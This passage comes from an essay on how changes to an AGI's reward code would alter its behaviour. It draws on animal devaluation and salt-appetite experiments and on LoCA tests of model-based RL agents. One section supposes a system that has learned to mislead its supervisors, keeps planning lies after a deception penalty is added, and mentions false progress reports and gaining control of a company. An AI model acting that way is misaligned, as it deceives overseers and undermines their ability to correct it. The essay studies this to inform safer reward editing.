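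Researchers disagree about why nearness matters. Byrnes suggests that visceral predictions fade quickly when a delay or another step comes before the outcome, while the critic's estimates extend much further back. On this account, a rat at the flap strongly expects to taste food, and an innate rule can combine that expectation with the rat's fullness, whereas a rat at the lever relies mostly on the critic. Byrnes has since said that he oversimplified this. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon, even the thought of a distant watermelon would presumably have turned his stomach, so at least some visceral predictions in humans must extend further than Byrnes first suggested.

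Balleine and colleagues consider a similar division, in which cues associated with the food drive the last action while a learned value of the food controls the earlier one. They also consider whether a single process could control both actions. The last action might bring to mind the food's most striking features, which illness spoils immediately, while the earlier action brings to mind only vaguer features that become unpleasant during re-tasting. They favour the division, partly because damage to one part of the nucleus accumbens (a region deep in the brain) removes the effect of food cues but not the effect of devaluation, while damage to another part does the reverse.

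Peter Dayan, one of Daw's co-authors, had earlier built such a division into a computer model in *Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. The model has a hard-wired evaluator that responds immediately to bodily state and a learned route that doesn't. The two compete to determine the value of a situation, and the hard-wired evaluator contributes more when the time between a cue and the reward is shorter. For actions further from the reward, the model adds a learned prediction of their consequences, which is sensitive to re-tasting. Dayan acknowledged that experiments did not fully determine the model's details. The model still shows that an agent could score nearby outcomes with innate rules and distant ones with learned values, so an edit to the innate rules would change behaviour towards nearby outcomes first.

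### Experience the experimenters missed

The case for re-tasting depends on knowing what the rats had experienced before. Shipley and Colwill reported in 1996 that their rats adjusted to thirst immediately, even though they had never drunk the sugar water while thirsty. Shipley and Colwill had used a weaker sugar solution than Dickinson and his colleagues. When Dickinson and Balleine tried a weaker solution, their rats also adjusted immediately.

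They suggested that dilute sugar water tastes much like plain water to a rat. All the rats had drunk plain water when thirsty all their lives, so they may already have known that a drink like it is good when they are thirsty. In Byrnes's terms, the critic generalised from plain water to dilute sugar water, but not as far as strong sugar water.

This explanation is reasonable, but it was proposed after the result and could explain away almost any immediate adjustment. An independent measure of how alike the two drinks taste to rats would make it more convincing. The direction of the change matters as well. In another experiment, rats trained while thirsty and tested while hungry pressed more for sugar water than for salt water, without having to learn about the drinks while hungry. The researchers attributed this to hunger and thirst affecting each other unequally. Thirsty rats tend to eat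 less, for example, so they may have been partly hungry during training and learned something about the sugar's value then.

The need for re-tasting is therefore repeatable under particular conditions, but it isn't a law of animal planning. It is easiest to see when the outcome is unfamiliar, the animal has never tasted anything similar in its current bodily state, and the action is some way from the reward. A newly edited AGI would be in a similar position.

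### Distant plans after an edit

If a brain-like AGI planned as these rats seem to, editing its reward code would change its more distant plans only after it had experienced the relevant outcomes under the new code. Suppose a system has learned that misleading its supervisors gets tasks approved, and the programmers add a penalty for deception. The system could still spend hours preparing a lie, because it would be comparing plans using an old estimate that favors deception. It might then drop the lie at the last moment, when it is close enough for the new penalty to apply.

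Experience should then have wide effects. The rats that sipped spoiled sugar water became less willing to perform an action even though they hadn't repeated it. A system that experienced the penalty once or twice might likewise lower its score for many plans that involve deception, including plans it had never tried. The number of plans affected would depend on which outcomes its estimate grouped together. A penalty for a false progress report might not carry over to a misleading silence, just as the rats' experience of water didn't carry over to strong sugar water.

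The programmers might also be able to supply the outcome without letting the system carry out the plan, much as the experimenters took away the lever and chain. This would be fairly easy for an outcome like a sensor reading or an approval message, but much harder for one that comes only once, such as gaining control of a company, or one that takes years to arrive. The system might not experience such an outcome under the new code until it was too late for the lesson to help.

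Humans can sometimes change their behaviour without first experiencing the changed reward, as the students who pressed for diamonds and gold did after an announcement. But they already valued money, and the announcement only changed what they believed would follow from collecting the reward. An edit to reward code instead changes how rewarding the outcome itself is. Telling an AGI about the edit would update its world model, which could then predict low reward for eating candy. Whether its plans to eat candy would then score lower depends on whether the planner uses this prediction or its old estimate of what candy is worth.

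Programmers also don't have to copy the requirement for re-tasting, since they could build a planner that runs the current reward code on its predictions. This seems feasible for a sweet taste, but for deception, the predictor that supplies the signal would have to recognise a lie in an imagined plan as reliably as in a real one.

### One system or two

How an edit spreads also depends on whether planning and habit belong to separate systems, as they do in the account by Daw and colleagues. The planning system stores a tree of what follows from each action: pressing the lever delivers food, and entering the magazine obtains it. The successful branch ends in a reward of 1, and the system calculates the value of pressing the lever by searching the tree. If that reward drops to zero, the value of pressing changes on the next search. The habit system has no tree to search and relies on stored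 values.

Daw and colleagues' main evidence for separate systems comes from brain damage. When researchers damage the dorsolateral striatum, or cut off its dopamine supply, rats learn the task fairly normally but stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Damage to any of several other regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex and part of the amygdala, makes rats insensitive to devaluation after only moderate training. Each system therefore seems able to take over when the other is impaired. Daw and colleagues assume the two are strictly separate to keep the model simple, but they accept that the real systems probably interact, especially during learning.

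A search through the tree can still use an outdated reward, because the reward at the end of a branch may itself be a learned value. A rat with an accurate tree would still fail a devaluation test if it had never tasted the food in its new state. An animal that ignores devaluation may therefore be acting from habit or planning with an outdated value.

Researchers borrow terms from AI, calling planning "model-based" and habit "model-free". Byrnes objects to these terms because he thinks "model-based" combines two very different things, the learned world model and the innate rules. Both can make an animal respond sensibly to a change in its bodily state, but only the world model predicts anything. The distinction is useful here because an edit rewrites only the rules.

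He also objects that the terms separate habits from plans, which he regards as the same sort of thing. On his account, the thought of biting your nails and the thought of going to the shop for candy are both states of the world model, and the critic evaluates both. The difference is whether the thought includes the consequences. For example, a plan to get candy has become a habit when someone walks to the shelf without thinking of the candy.

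The brain-damage evidence doesn't settle this dispute. It shows that some regions matter more for responding to devaluation and others for ignoring it, which is what two separate systems would produce. But a single system could give similar results if some of those regions help the animal keep the outcome in mind and others store the appeal of the action itself. Byrnes relies on the idea that the whole cortex runs roughly the same learning algorithm, which not every neuroscientist accepts. He also considers devaluation experiments a poor way to work out how the brain is organised, because several explanations usually fit each result.

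The two accounts suggest different ways for programmers to make an edit affect behaviour sooner. In the model from Daw and colleagues, the less uncertain system takes control. An edit alone wouldn't make the habit system less certain, because its stored values would still match everything it had experienced. The habit system could therefore keep control of a well-practised action even after the planning system had learned the outcome's new value, until the action brought enough disappointing results. On Byrnes's account, the same action might change sooner if something made the AGI think about the outcome before acting, provided that the critic had already learned the outcome's new value.

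## What artificial agents do after a reward change, and how replay can rewrite their values

The animal experiments could only approximate an edit to the reward function, but researchers can change an artificial agent's reward function directly, partway through training. The agents they have used are far simpler than a brain-like AGI would be, but most, like a brain-like AGI, combine a reward signal, a learned world model and a critic.

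### A test with two goals

One such test is Local Change Adaptation (LoCA), which van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) introduced in *The LoCA Regret*. They modelled it on neuroscientists' tests for planning in humans and animals. The agent moves around a space with a goal at each end, and we can call these the changing goal and the steady goal. The test then runs as follows:

1. The changing goal pays 4, the steady goal pays 2 and nothing else pays anything. The agent trains from starting points all over the space until it heads for the changing goal from almost everywhere.
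2. The researchers cut the changing goal's reward to 1 without telling the agent.
3. Every training episode now starts in a small zone around the changing goal. The agent can't leave this zone, so it collects the reward of 1 again and again and sees nothing of the rest of the space.
4. The researchers put the agent back in the wider space and check whether it heads for the steady goal.

By the last step, the agent has learned where the steady goal is, that it gives a reward of 2, and that the changing goal now gives only 1. But no TD update has changed the stored values of places outside the zone, so an agent that relied on those values alone would still head for the changing goal. The rats that re-tasted sugar water with the lever and chain removed were in much the same position.

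Van Seijen and colleagues then let the agent train everywhere again and tested it at intervals. Their score, the LoCA regret, measures how much extra training the agent needs before it reliably reaches the steady goal. An agent that failed completely for 1,000 steps and then always succeeded would score 1,000, and an ideal planner would score 0. On a small grid, a planner that recalculated all its values after every step scored 0. Sarsa(λ), a standard algorithm that learns stored values without a world model, scored 14,920.

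They also tested MuZero, which plans with a learned model and had set records on Atari games. The task was Mountain Car, in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The reward for reaching the top changed, while the reward for standing almost still at the bottom stayed the same. Lower scores were better. MuZero scored 2,240 with the best of six settings and between 2,460 and 6,120 with the others, while Sarsa(λ) scored 7,300. Planning helped MuZero, but it still needed new experience to correct choices that an ideal planner would have changed immediately. PlaNet, another agent with a learned world model, received no score because it never learned the original task.

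### Three similar planners

*Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues, 2022) turned LoCA into a pass-or-fail test. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible average reward across the whole space while its training is still confined to the zone. The paper applied this test to three simple planners that stored their values and predictions in tables, without neural networks, on a grid where a quarter of all moves went in a random direction. All three learned the original task about equally well, but only one passed the test.

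After each step, the successful planner picked a place at random from the whole grid, used its world model to look one step ahead from there, and updated that place's value. It therefore kept revising the values of places it no longer visited, and the effect of the lower reward gradually spread across the grid.

Another planner was identical except that it updated only the value of the place it was in, so training in the zone left the values everywhere else unchanged. When it returned to the wider space, it still looked one step ahead before moving, but it found an old value there. Wan and colleagues call this their first failure mode, in which the planner depends on a value function that it updates only for the current situation.

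They think MuZero has a version of the same problem. MuZero calculates a target value for each moment it experiences and stores it with the record. When it later replays the record, it trains the critic partly on this stored target. Replaying records from outside the zone therefore keeps training the critic toward values from before the change. This kind of replay would make an edit to reward code less effective, because each replay would renew the old values.

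The third planner updated places at random, as the successful one did, but its world model predicted two steps ahead from a single action. The result of the second step depends on the agent's next action. The model had learned from an agent that always headed for the changing goal, so it predicted the second step as if the agent would keep doing so. Experience inside the zone could not correct these predictions for places outside it. This is the second failure mode, in which the model's predictions depend on the agent's old behaviour.

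Van Seijen and colleagues had already measured this effect. Their planner had a LoCA regret of 1,680 when its model predicted one step ahead, 24,870 with two steps and 34,770 with five. When the agents learned the second task with no earlier training, the order reversed and the five-step model did best. A design that speeds up ordinary learning can therefore make an agent much slower to respond to a changed reward.

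The two planners that failed also earned less reward than Sarsa(λ), which had no world model. Sarsa(λ) kept going to the changing goal and collected its reward of 1, while the failed planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. An AGI that had only partly adjusted to an edit might likewise behave worse, for a while, than one the edit had not yet affected.

### Old records and lost knowledge

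Wan and colleagues next tested two agents whose world models are neural networks. PlaNet chooses actions by searching through imagined action sequences. DreamerV2 uses imagined experience to train a critic and an actor, a separate network that chooses the actions. Both agents had to move a jointed arm until its tip rested on one of two targets, using only a small image of the scene. DreamerV2 trained for 1,000,000 steps before the reward change and 500,000 in the zone afterwards; the corresponding figures for PlaNet were 300,000 and 250,000.

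Neither agent adapted. Both learn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience that the agent samples from repeatedly. When the researchers left the buffer alone, it still held many records of the changing goal giving a reward of 4, and the world model kept overestimating that goal's reward. Under every setting the researchers used, the agents stayed below 80% of the best possible return, even after they were allowed to train everywhere again. Interference from old records in a large buffer is the third failure mode.

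The researchers also tried emptying the buffer when the reward changed and refilling it with 50 episodes of random actions. The world model then learned the correct reward for the changing goal, but its reward predictions for the rest of the space became badly wrong. Neural networks tend to lose what they have learned when they train only on something else, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. This fourth failure mode makes the third hard to avoid, because a buffer small enough to drop misleading records also loses records that are still correct.

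A later experiment, in *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023), shows how much old records can distort an agent's reward predictions. After one goal's reward dropped from 4 to 1, DreamerV2 with a large replay buffer predicted about 2.5, as we would expect from an even mix of old and new records. The other goal's reward stayed at 2, so DreamerV2 still predicted more reward from the worse goal.

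We can work out how many old records it takes to cause this. Suppose the model predicts the average of the rewards on record for the changing goal, and a share p of those records is old. The prediction is then

4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p

This is above 2 whenever p is more than a third, so the agent would need more than twice as many new visits to the changing goal as old ones to bring it below 2. For the candy whose reward fell from +10 to −10, the average would turn negative only once new records outnumbered old ones. A system with 5,000 records of eating it would have to eat more than 5,000 pieces under the new code, whereas a simple TD update without replay needed seven. Real networks don't average their records this exactly, but a long memory can delay an edit as well as help it.

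MuZero, PlaNet and DreamerV2 date from 2019 and 2020, so these results identify design choices that block adaptation but do not establish how newer agents would perform. In *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup repeated the test with the standard versions of PlaNet, Dreamer and a simpler agent called deep Dyna-Q, and all three still failed. Several studies from 2026 used the newer agent DreamerV3, but they changed the task or how the environment worked, not the reward for one outcome in an otherwise unchanged world.

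### Learning from imagined experience

In 1990, Richard Sutton proposed Dyna, a method that lets a world model correct stored values between actions. The agent picks a situation and an action from memory, uses the world model to predict what would follow, and applies the TD update as if the predicted outcome had happened. The agent still acts on its stored values, but those values can change without new experience.

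In the candy example, the system had to make 27 trips to the shelf before the cue's value turned negative. A Dyna agent could imagine those trips instead, and it could need fewer of them. An accurate model gives the expected result of an action, so the agent can replace its old estimate with that result instead of moving a tenth of the way towards it. The three planners on the grid updated their values this way. If the agent updated the outcome first, then the approach and then the cue, three imagined steps would set all three values to −10. In the opposite order, it would need three rounds of all three updates, because in the first round the cue would only copy the approach's old value.

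All this assumes that the imagined candy brings the new reward. If the world model has learned to predict a reward of +10 for candy, each imagined trip reinforces the old value that the programmers wanted to change. Most agents of this type learn their reward estimates from experience. Van Seijen and colleagues mention one exception, a family called PETS, which has access to the true reward function. They regard this as a limitation because a designer can't always supply that function. For an edit it would be an advantage, because the programmers of a brain-like AGI would have the new reward code and could run it on any imagined outcome that the code can read.

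Dyna can't correct errors in the world model's other predictions, either. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes a DreamerV2 agent that had learned to take a long route around lava. When the lava became harmless, the long route still led to the goal, so the agent had no reason to touch the lava. Its world model kept predicting harm, and its behaviour never changed. The system that avoided a food because of an old bad taste had the same problem. Here, though, the error is in the world model, so thousands of imagined trips would only repeat it.

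Wan and colleagues built a Dyna agent that passed LoCA on Mountain Car. It used simple linear estimates instead of neural networks and started its imagined steps from situations it had recently visited. An earlier version, which started them from artificial situations that could never occur, had failed. When the researchers replaced the linear estimates with neural networks, the agent failed for the same reasons as DreamerV2. After training in the zone for long enough, it completely forgot the steady goal's reward.

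### Discarding only what is out of date

Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues avoid choosing between a large buffer and a small one by changing which record a full buffer drops. Their buffer drops the oldest record of a situation similar to the new one, rather than the oldest record overall, as an ordinary buffer does. Each new visit to the changing goal therefore replaces an old record of the same place and leaves the records of the steady goal alone. To judge similarity, the agent first explores at random and learns which situations are a single action apart.

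With this buffer, deep Dyna-Q, PlaNet and DreamerV2 all passed. DreamerV2 now predicted a reward of about 1 for the changing goal without forgetting the steady one. The improvement came from keeping the right records, since on Mountain Car the new buffer held about 30,000 of them, compared with 4.5 million in the best ordinary buffer.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of events, so deleting single records would have left gaps. The researchers instead kept the sequences and blanked out only the outdated rewards, so the agent could still learn from them how the arm moves. This method suits an edit to reward code well, because the edit makes the recorded rewards wrong but leaves the recorded events accurate.

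Another result shows how programmers could test an edit too early and wrongly conclude that it had worked. On a small grid, two agents with very large ordinary buffers came close to the best performance soon after the reward change. At that point, new records of the changing goal already outnumbered the old ones, and records of the steady goal were still in the buffer. Later the records of the steady goal dropped out and performance fell.

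The tasks were also easy. The agents could discover everything by acting at random, and on the arm task they needed only about 25 actions to reach a goal. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues warn that longer tasks might also require better planning.

Alver and colleagues divided the world model instead of changing the buffer's rule. Separate parts of the model predicted rewards near the changing goal, near the steady goal and everywhere else. When the agent met an unfamiliar reward, it cleared the records for that region and retrained only that region's part of the model. These agents adapted faster than those with local forgetting. They also passed when the researchers added random noise to the rewards and made the zone slippery. But the agent found its regions by grouping places with similar rewards, which is easy when the rewards are 4, 2 and 0. Reward code with many interacting rules might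 not divide a system's experience so cleanly.

Two papers from September 2026 study when an agent should discard old experience after its environment starts to work differently, such as when a robot has to carry a new load. In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, a DreamerV3 agent monitors its prediction errors and discards most of its old records when those errors reveal a change. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* compares keeping all data with keeping only recent data. Age is a useful guide to what to discard after a lasting change, but it is less useful when earlier conditions return.

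Neither approach applies directly to a reward edit. The edit leaves the world model's predictions of events accurate, so an agent that looks for errors in those predictions might not detect it. Discarding old records would remove some inaccurate rewards, but also accurate information about the world.

### Rescoring old experience

The programmers could instead keep the records and correct the rewards in them. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) did this routinely during training in *PEBBLE*. A human teacher compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour, and the system learns a reward model from these preferences. Whenever the reward model changes, the system relabels all the agent's past experience with the new rewards, and the agent keeps learning from it. Lee and colleagues used this method to teach a variety of movement and robotic manipulation skills.

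A PEBBLE agent therefore goes through many reward changes during training, while it is still learning what its teacher wants. An edit to a mature AGI might reverse something it had pursued successfully for years, which is a much larger correction, but the procedure would be the same.

Relabelling would change all 5,000 candy records from +10 to −10 in a single pass, and the critic could then learn from them by replay without the system eating any more candy. Relabelling could also help with things the system never tries, such as an avoided food that the edit has made worth +10. The system may still have records from when it first learned to avoid the food, and once the new code has rescored them, replay can raise the food's stored value. Likewise, a system could learn about a new penalty for deception from records of its past lies instead of by telling new ones.

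Whether replay can rewrite old values depends on which experiences the system has kept. An ordinary buffer may have dropped the early ones, whereas a buffer with local forgetting would tend to keep some. The records must also contain everything the reward code reads. If a rule depends on hunger, a record of eating candy is of little use unless it includes how hungry the system was. If the programmers add a deception predictor along with the penalty, they would have to run it on the old records too.

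Rescoring would achieve less for moments recorded in Byrnes's defer-to-predictor mode, because the new score would only be the critic's current guess. If the programmers had deleted the rule about sweet tastes, rescoring 5,000 such records of candy could leave candy's value unchanged.

### Training a new critic

Programmers could go further and replace the old critic with an untrained one, which would learn from relabelled records or imagined experience before the system acted again. For a simple table of values, this saves only a modest number of updates. If the candy's value starts at +10 and each update closes a tenth of the gap to the new value of −10, it takes 29 updates to come within 1 of the new value, compared with 22 when starting from zero.

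Dohare and colleagues found that neural networks can lose their ability to learn, which is a stronger reason to start again with a new critic. But the new critic could recover the values that the edit didn't affect only if the records or the world model covered the relevant situations. If the old critic had learned over many years to value cautious ways of doing a job, the new one might not learn this from records that showed mostly recent successes.

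Even a correct critic might not be enough, because in Dreamer-family agents the actor chooses the actions. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained such agents on a series of tasks and kept all their past experience in the buffer. The agents still estimated reward and value accurately for the earlier tasks but could no longer perform them. Further reinforcement learning in imagination didn't restore a lost skill in any of three runs, while training the actor to imitate the imagined episodes that the world model had rated highly restored it in all three.

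The result comes from only three runs, and Nijjer changed the task rather than the reward for a familiar outcome. It still shows that an agent can have good values and behave poorly. After retraining a critic, programmers would have to check what the system does as well as how it scores situations.

### Critics that store features

Some critics would need no replay at all after certain edits, because they store predictions of what will happen and work out its value only when they need it. André Barreto and colleagues described such a method in 2016, in a paper on successor features. Features here are measurable aspects of events, such as a sweet taste. For each situation s, the critic learns the expected total of each feature from then on, with later events counting for less:

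ψ(s) = expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

Here φ₀ is the list of features at the present step, φ₁ the list at the next step, and so on. The critic can learn ψ by TD updates, with features in place of rewards. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, with weights w, the value of the situation is the same weighted sum of the totals:

V(s) = w₁ψ₁(s) + w₂ψ₂(s)

An edit that changes only the weights changes every value immediately, so the cue, the approach and the candy would all turn negative.

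Suppose a household robot stands in a hallway between a kitchen and an office. Its reward code gives +10 for each sweet taste and +2 for each thank-you. In the kitchen it has always eaten the candy, and in the office it has always helped someone and received one thank-you. The programmers then change the reward for a sweet taste to −10. The table leaves out discounting.

| Course of action | Sweet tastes | Thank-yous | Value before the edit | Value after the edit |
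|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the kitchen and eat the candy | 1 | 0 | +10 | −10 |
| Go to the office and help | 0 | 1 | +2 | +2 |
| Go to the kitchen and wash the dishes | 0 | 3 | +6 | +6 |

The robot switches to the office on its next choice without eating any more candy. But its best choice is now to go to the kitchen and wash the dishes, where it could earn +6. It values the kitchen at −10 because its stored features for the kitchen describe what happened under its old policy of eating the candy. This resembles the second failure mode in LoCA, where the predictions also assume that the agent will behave as it used to.

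A partial solution is to store features for several policies and use whichever scores best under the new weights. If the robot had also learned what follows from washing the dishes, it would choose that at once. Zero-shot reinforcement learning extends this idea by having the agent first learn a wide range of behaviours and their long-term results without a fixed task. When someone supplies a reward function, the agent selects a suitable behaviour without further training. However, it can only select from behaviours it has learned, and these may not include one that suits the new reward.

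The features are also fixed in advance. If none of them tracks deception, no choice of weights can penalise it, and the programmers would have to add a feature and let the critic learn to predict it. A rule that rewards sweet tastes only when the robot is hungry would need a feature that combines the two. Wan and colleagues mention learned features of this kind as one way for an agent to adapt quickly, but they designed LoCA to test whether an agent adapts by planning with its world model. Byrnes's critic stores a single estimate of how good a thought is, so editing the weights in the reward code wouldn't update it in this way. His visceral predictions are more like features, although he describes them as mostly short-range.

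### Rest and revaluation in people

People may also revise stored values between choices, as a Dyna agent does. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) tested this with a computer game in which students chose between two pictures on an opening screen. Picture A paid 2 cents and led to a green screen, while picture B paid 1 cent and led to a blue one. The students first learned which picture led where, then made 20 choices for money on the opening screen alone. Nearly all came to prefer A.

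The students then practised on the green and blue screens without going through the opening screen. Choices on the green screen paid 1 or 2 cents, and choices on the blue screen paid 10 or 25. Finally, they returned to the opening screen for ten more choices. They didn't see what they had earned until the end. Only the payments on the opening screen counted at this stage, so A was still the better choice.

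A student who relied on values learned only from complete sequences would have favoured A, because the students had never gone from picture B to the large rewards in one run. A student who planned ahead and understood the final stage would also have favoured A. But if the students had used their knowledge of the screens to pass the large rewards back to picture B, its stored value would have risen, so Gershman and colleagues expected a Dyna-like learner to switch towards B.

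Many students switched. The researchers also gave some students a second task, counting high-pitched tones, to see whether mental effort mattered. The table shows how often students chose B before and after they learned about the large rewards.

| Experiment and condition | Chose B before | Chose B after |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no counting | 12% | 56% |
| 1: counting while learning the new rewards | 11% | 41% |
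| 3: counting while learning, then no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3: counting while learning, then three minutes' rest | 11% | 54% |
| 4B: no counting | 10% | 46% |
| 4B: counting during the final choices | 8% | 48% |

Students were less likely to switch if they counted while learning the new rewards, but three minutes of sitting quietly with piano music largely made up for this. In another experiment, giving them 50 practice choices on the later screens instead of 30 also largely made up for it. Dyna predicts these results if counting interferes with replay and extra time allows more replay. Counting during the final choices made no clear difference, although it should have disrupted any planning the students were doing then.

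Other explanations are possible. The students who counted tones also learned the new rewards less well, which might explain why fewer of them switched. But with 50 practice choices, they switched about as often as the others despite still learning less well. Some students may have planned ahead in the final stage because they misunderstood which payments counted. Gershman and colleagues gave clearer instructions in experiment 4B and saw a similar switch, but they accept that they can't rule out every explanation of this kind from their data. The effect of the rest period is also ambiguous, since students could have spent those three minutes deliberately thinking about the game.

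The researchers had no direct evidence from the brain that planning and stored values work together in this way. They cite recordings from the rat hippocampus in which cells that track location fire in sequence while the animal rests, as if it were travelling along a path. These recordings make replay plausible but don't show that it changed the students' choices.

If people do learn this way, a brain-like AGI could spread a new value to earlier steps while it was idle, without repeating each step ten times. But it would still have to acquire the new value first. The students had already collected the 10 and 25 cents many times before their preference for picture B increased, just as the LoCA agents had repeatedly collected the reduced reward.

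## The salt experiments: a cue changes its worth before the outcome is tasted again

Unlike those students and agents, rats in a series of salt experiments changed their response to a cue before they had experienced the new value of its outcome.

Salt suits this kind of test because its appeal depends heavily on the state of the body. Rats with enough sodium avoid very salty water, but rats short of sodium drink it eagerly even if they have never tasted it before, so the appetite seems to be innate. Researchers can also cause a shortage overnight. Laboratory food contains plenty of salt, and Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) point out in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* that laboratory animals almost never run short of it. A rat's first salt appetite is therefore a state it has had little or no chance to learn about, much as a trained AGI would have had no chance to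 learn about new reward code.

### A disgusting cue becomes attractive

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, trained 12 rats in a cage where three metal levers could slide out of the walls. The salt lever appeared with a sound, and about eight seconds later a tube in the rat's mouth delivered a 9% salt solution, three times as salty as seawater. A second lever, with a different sound, was followed by a 17% sugar solution, and a third was followed by nothing. The liquids arrived whatever the rats did, and pressing the levers had no effect.

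The rats had at least 50 of these pairings while their salt balance was normal. They gaped in disgust at the salt solution and soon learned to turn away from the lever that came before it, and some pressed themselves against the opposite wall. The rats walked up to the sugar lever and nibbled it.

One night, the researchers injected the rats with furosemide and deoxycorticosterone, two drugs that together imitate the signals the brain receives when the body lacks sodium. The next day the levers appeared again, but no liquid followed. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it came out, and within a few seconds they were grasping, sniffing and nibbling it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. After that first appearance they all stayed within 8 cm of it, and one rat had gone to the slot in the wall before the lever emerged.

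| Lever | What followed it in training | Response in normal salt balance | Response during the first salt appetite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salt | 9% salt solution | Turned away and retreated | Approached, sniffed and nibbled |
| Sugar | 17% sugar solution | Approached and nibbled | No reliable change |
| Control | Nothing | Almost no approach | Almost no approach |

Over 80% of the rats also stuck out their tongues or licked their paws towards the end of the salt lever's appearances, as rats do when something tastes good.

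Later the same day, the researchers let the salt solution follow the lever again. The rats now showed 40 times as many signs of pleasure at the taste as on any earlier day, and less than half as much disgust. But tasting the salt didn't make the lever any more attractive than it had already become.

The rats then had several days to restore their salt balance before another test without liquid. They partly went back to avoiding the salt lever, although they had not tasted the 9% solution since the day they enjoyed it. If their behaviour had depended only on a value updated by their latest experience, the lever should have stayed attractive. At least part of its appeal must therefore have depended on their current need for salt.

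### What the first appearance rules out

Relearning by TD updates can't explain this result. Suppose training gave the salt lever a stored value of −10 and the learning rate is 0.1, as in the candy example. When the lever appears and nothing follows, the value moves a tenth of the way towards zero, to −9. After ten appearances it is still about −3.5. However many times the lever appears without salt, the value can't rise above zero, so the rats might stop avoiding the lever but would have no reason to chew it. The rats also approached the lever on its first appearance, before they could learn that no salt was coming.

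Incentive learning can't explain it either, because the rats had never tasted the strong solution while they needed salt.

A general increase in excitement is a more plausible alternative. *Signal Transduction of Mineralocorticoid and Angiotensin II Receptors*, a review of the hormones behind salt appetite, describes several ways these hormones act on the dopamine system. Deoxycorticosterone, one of the two drugs Robinson and Berridge used, seems to increase the brain's production of dopamine. The rats might therefore have become more responsive to cues in general, but they still ignored the control lever and were no keener on the sugar lever than before. The sugar lever is the weaker check, since the rats already liked it a great deal and may have had little room to like it more. Even so, a general boost to learned reactions should have made the rats avoid the salt lever more strongly.

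Robinson and Berridge also accept that the sugar lever may have helped. The rats may have found it easier to treat a second lever as worth approaching because they had already learned to approach the first. This could explain why they showed their new interest by nibbling a lever, but not why they nibbled the salt lever and ignored the control.

The experiment provides less evidence about planning. The lever had never delivered salt in response to anything the rats did, so gnawing it was not a sensible way to get salt. Their reaction to the cue had changed, but such a reaction doesn't necessarily help an animal choose between two courses of action. The cue's stored value might also have stayed the same, with something else overriding it while the salt shortage lasted. The partial return of avoidance would fit this explanation, which would mean that old values can resurface once the override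 ends.

With only 12 rats, a small effect would be doubtful. This one was large, and it appeared in essentially every animal.

### Activity in the brain

Robinson and Berridge used 21 other rats to see which parts of the brain were active. They counted cells containing Fos, a protein that neurons make after strong activity. Some of the rats saw the salt lever while they had a salt appetite. Compared with rats in normal salt balance, their Fos was up by about 1,700% in one part of the nucleus accumbens, by more than 600% in part of the ventral pallidum (another region involved in reward), and by more than 450% in the ventral tegmental area, which contains many of the brain's dopamine neurons. Rats that had a salt appetite but didn't see the lever showed smaller increases, in fewer regions.

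Activity was therefore higher with the lever and the appetite together than with the appetite alone. However, Fos builds up slowly, so it can't show whether the activity made the lever attractive or resulted from the sniffing and gnawing. The groups were also small, and some of the increases were not statistically reliable, including one of more than 300% in the orbitofrontal cortex.

Recordings from neurons give better information about timing. Tindell, Smith and colleagues (2009), in *Dynamic Computation of Incentive Salience*, had already recorded from the ventral pallidum as rats went through a similar change. They concluded that the brain can combine a new bodily state with what a cue already brings to mind, so that the cue becomes "wanted" even though its outcome has never been pleasant. Berridge worked on both studies, so neither is an independent check on the other.

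Chang, Smedley and colleagues (2017), in *Optogenetic Inhibition of Ventral Pallidum Neurons Impairs Context-Driven Salt Seeking*, tested whether the activity matters for behaviour. They used light to silence neurons in the ventral pallidum, which made rats worse at seeking salt in a place they associated with it. The region therefore contributes to the new behaviour, but it may not be where the brain works out the cue's new worth, since silencing a region that only passes the result on would also impair the search.

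### Flavours, places and levers

Other researchers had found that a need for salt immediately changed how rats responded to quite different cues. In experiments that Robinson and Berridge review, rats that had tasted salt together with an almond or banana flavour drank more of that flavour once they were short of sodium.

*A latent cue preference based on sodium depletion in rats* (Stouffer and White, 2005) used places as cues. Rats drank salt solution in one compartment and water in the one next to it, on alternate days. The researchers then took the drinks away and let the rats move freely between the two compartments. Rats that were short of sodium preferred the salt compartment, and rats with normal sodium preferred the water compartment. When the researchers switched which group was short of sodium, the preferences switched too. The rats had evidently learned where the salt was and used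 this knowledge according to what they needed at the time.

In these earlier studies, the rats may have treated the flavour or the place as a possible way to get relief, without finding it attractive in itself. Robinson and Berridge designed their experiment partly to settle this, and the rats' gnawing suggests that they did find the lever itself attractive. The rats had also actively avoided the lever at first, so the change is more striking than a mild preference for one compartment over another.

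Experiments in which a rat must act to get the salt are more relevant to planning. Krieckhaus and Wolf reported in 1968 that rats short of sodium pressed a lever more if it had earlier produced salt solution, even though they had never tasted salt while short of sodium. It looks as if the rats needed salt, remembered that the lever produced it, and pressed. That would be planning with an immediately updated value, which the thirsty rats in Dickinson's experiments did not manage with sugar water.

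Dickinson and Nicholas examined this more closely in 1983. In outline, their rats could get salt water in one place and plain water in another. Some rats had to press a lever to get the salt water, while the plain water became available from time to time without pressing. For the others, it was the reverse. Both groups had about the same amount of experience with each drink. The researchers then made the rats short of sodium and tested them with neither drink available.

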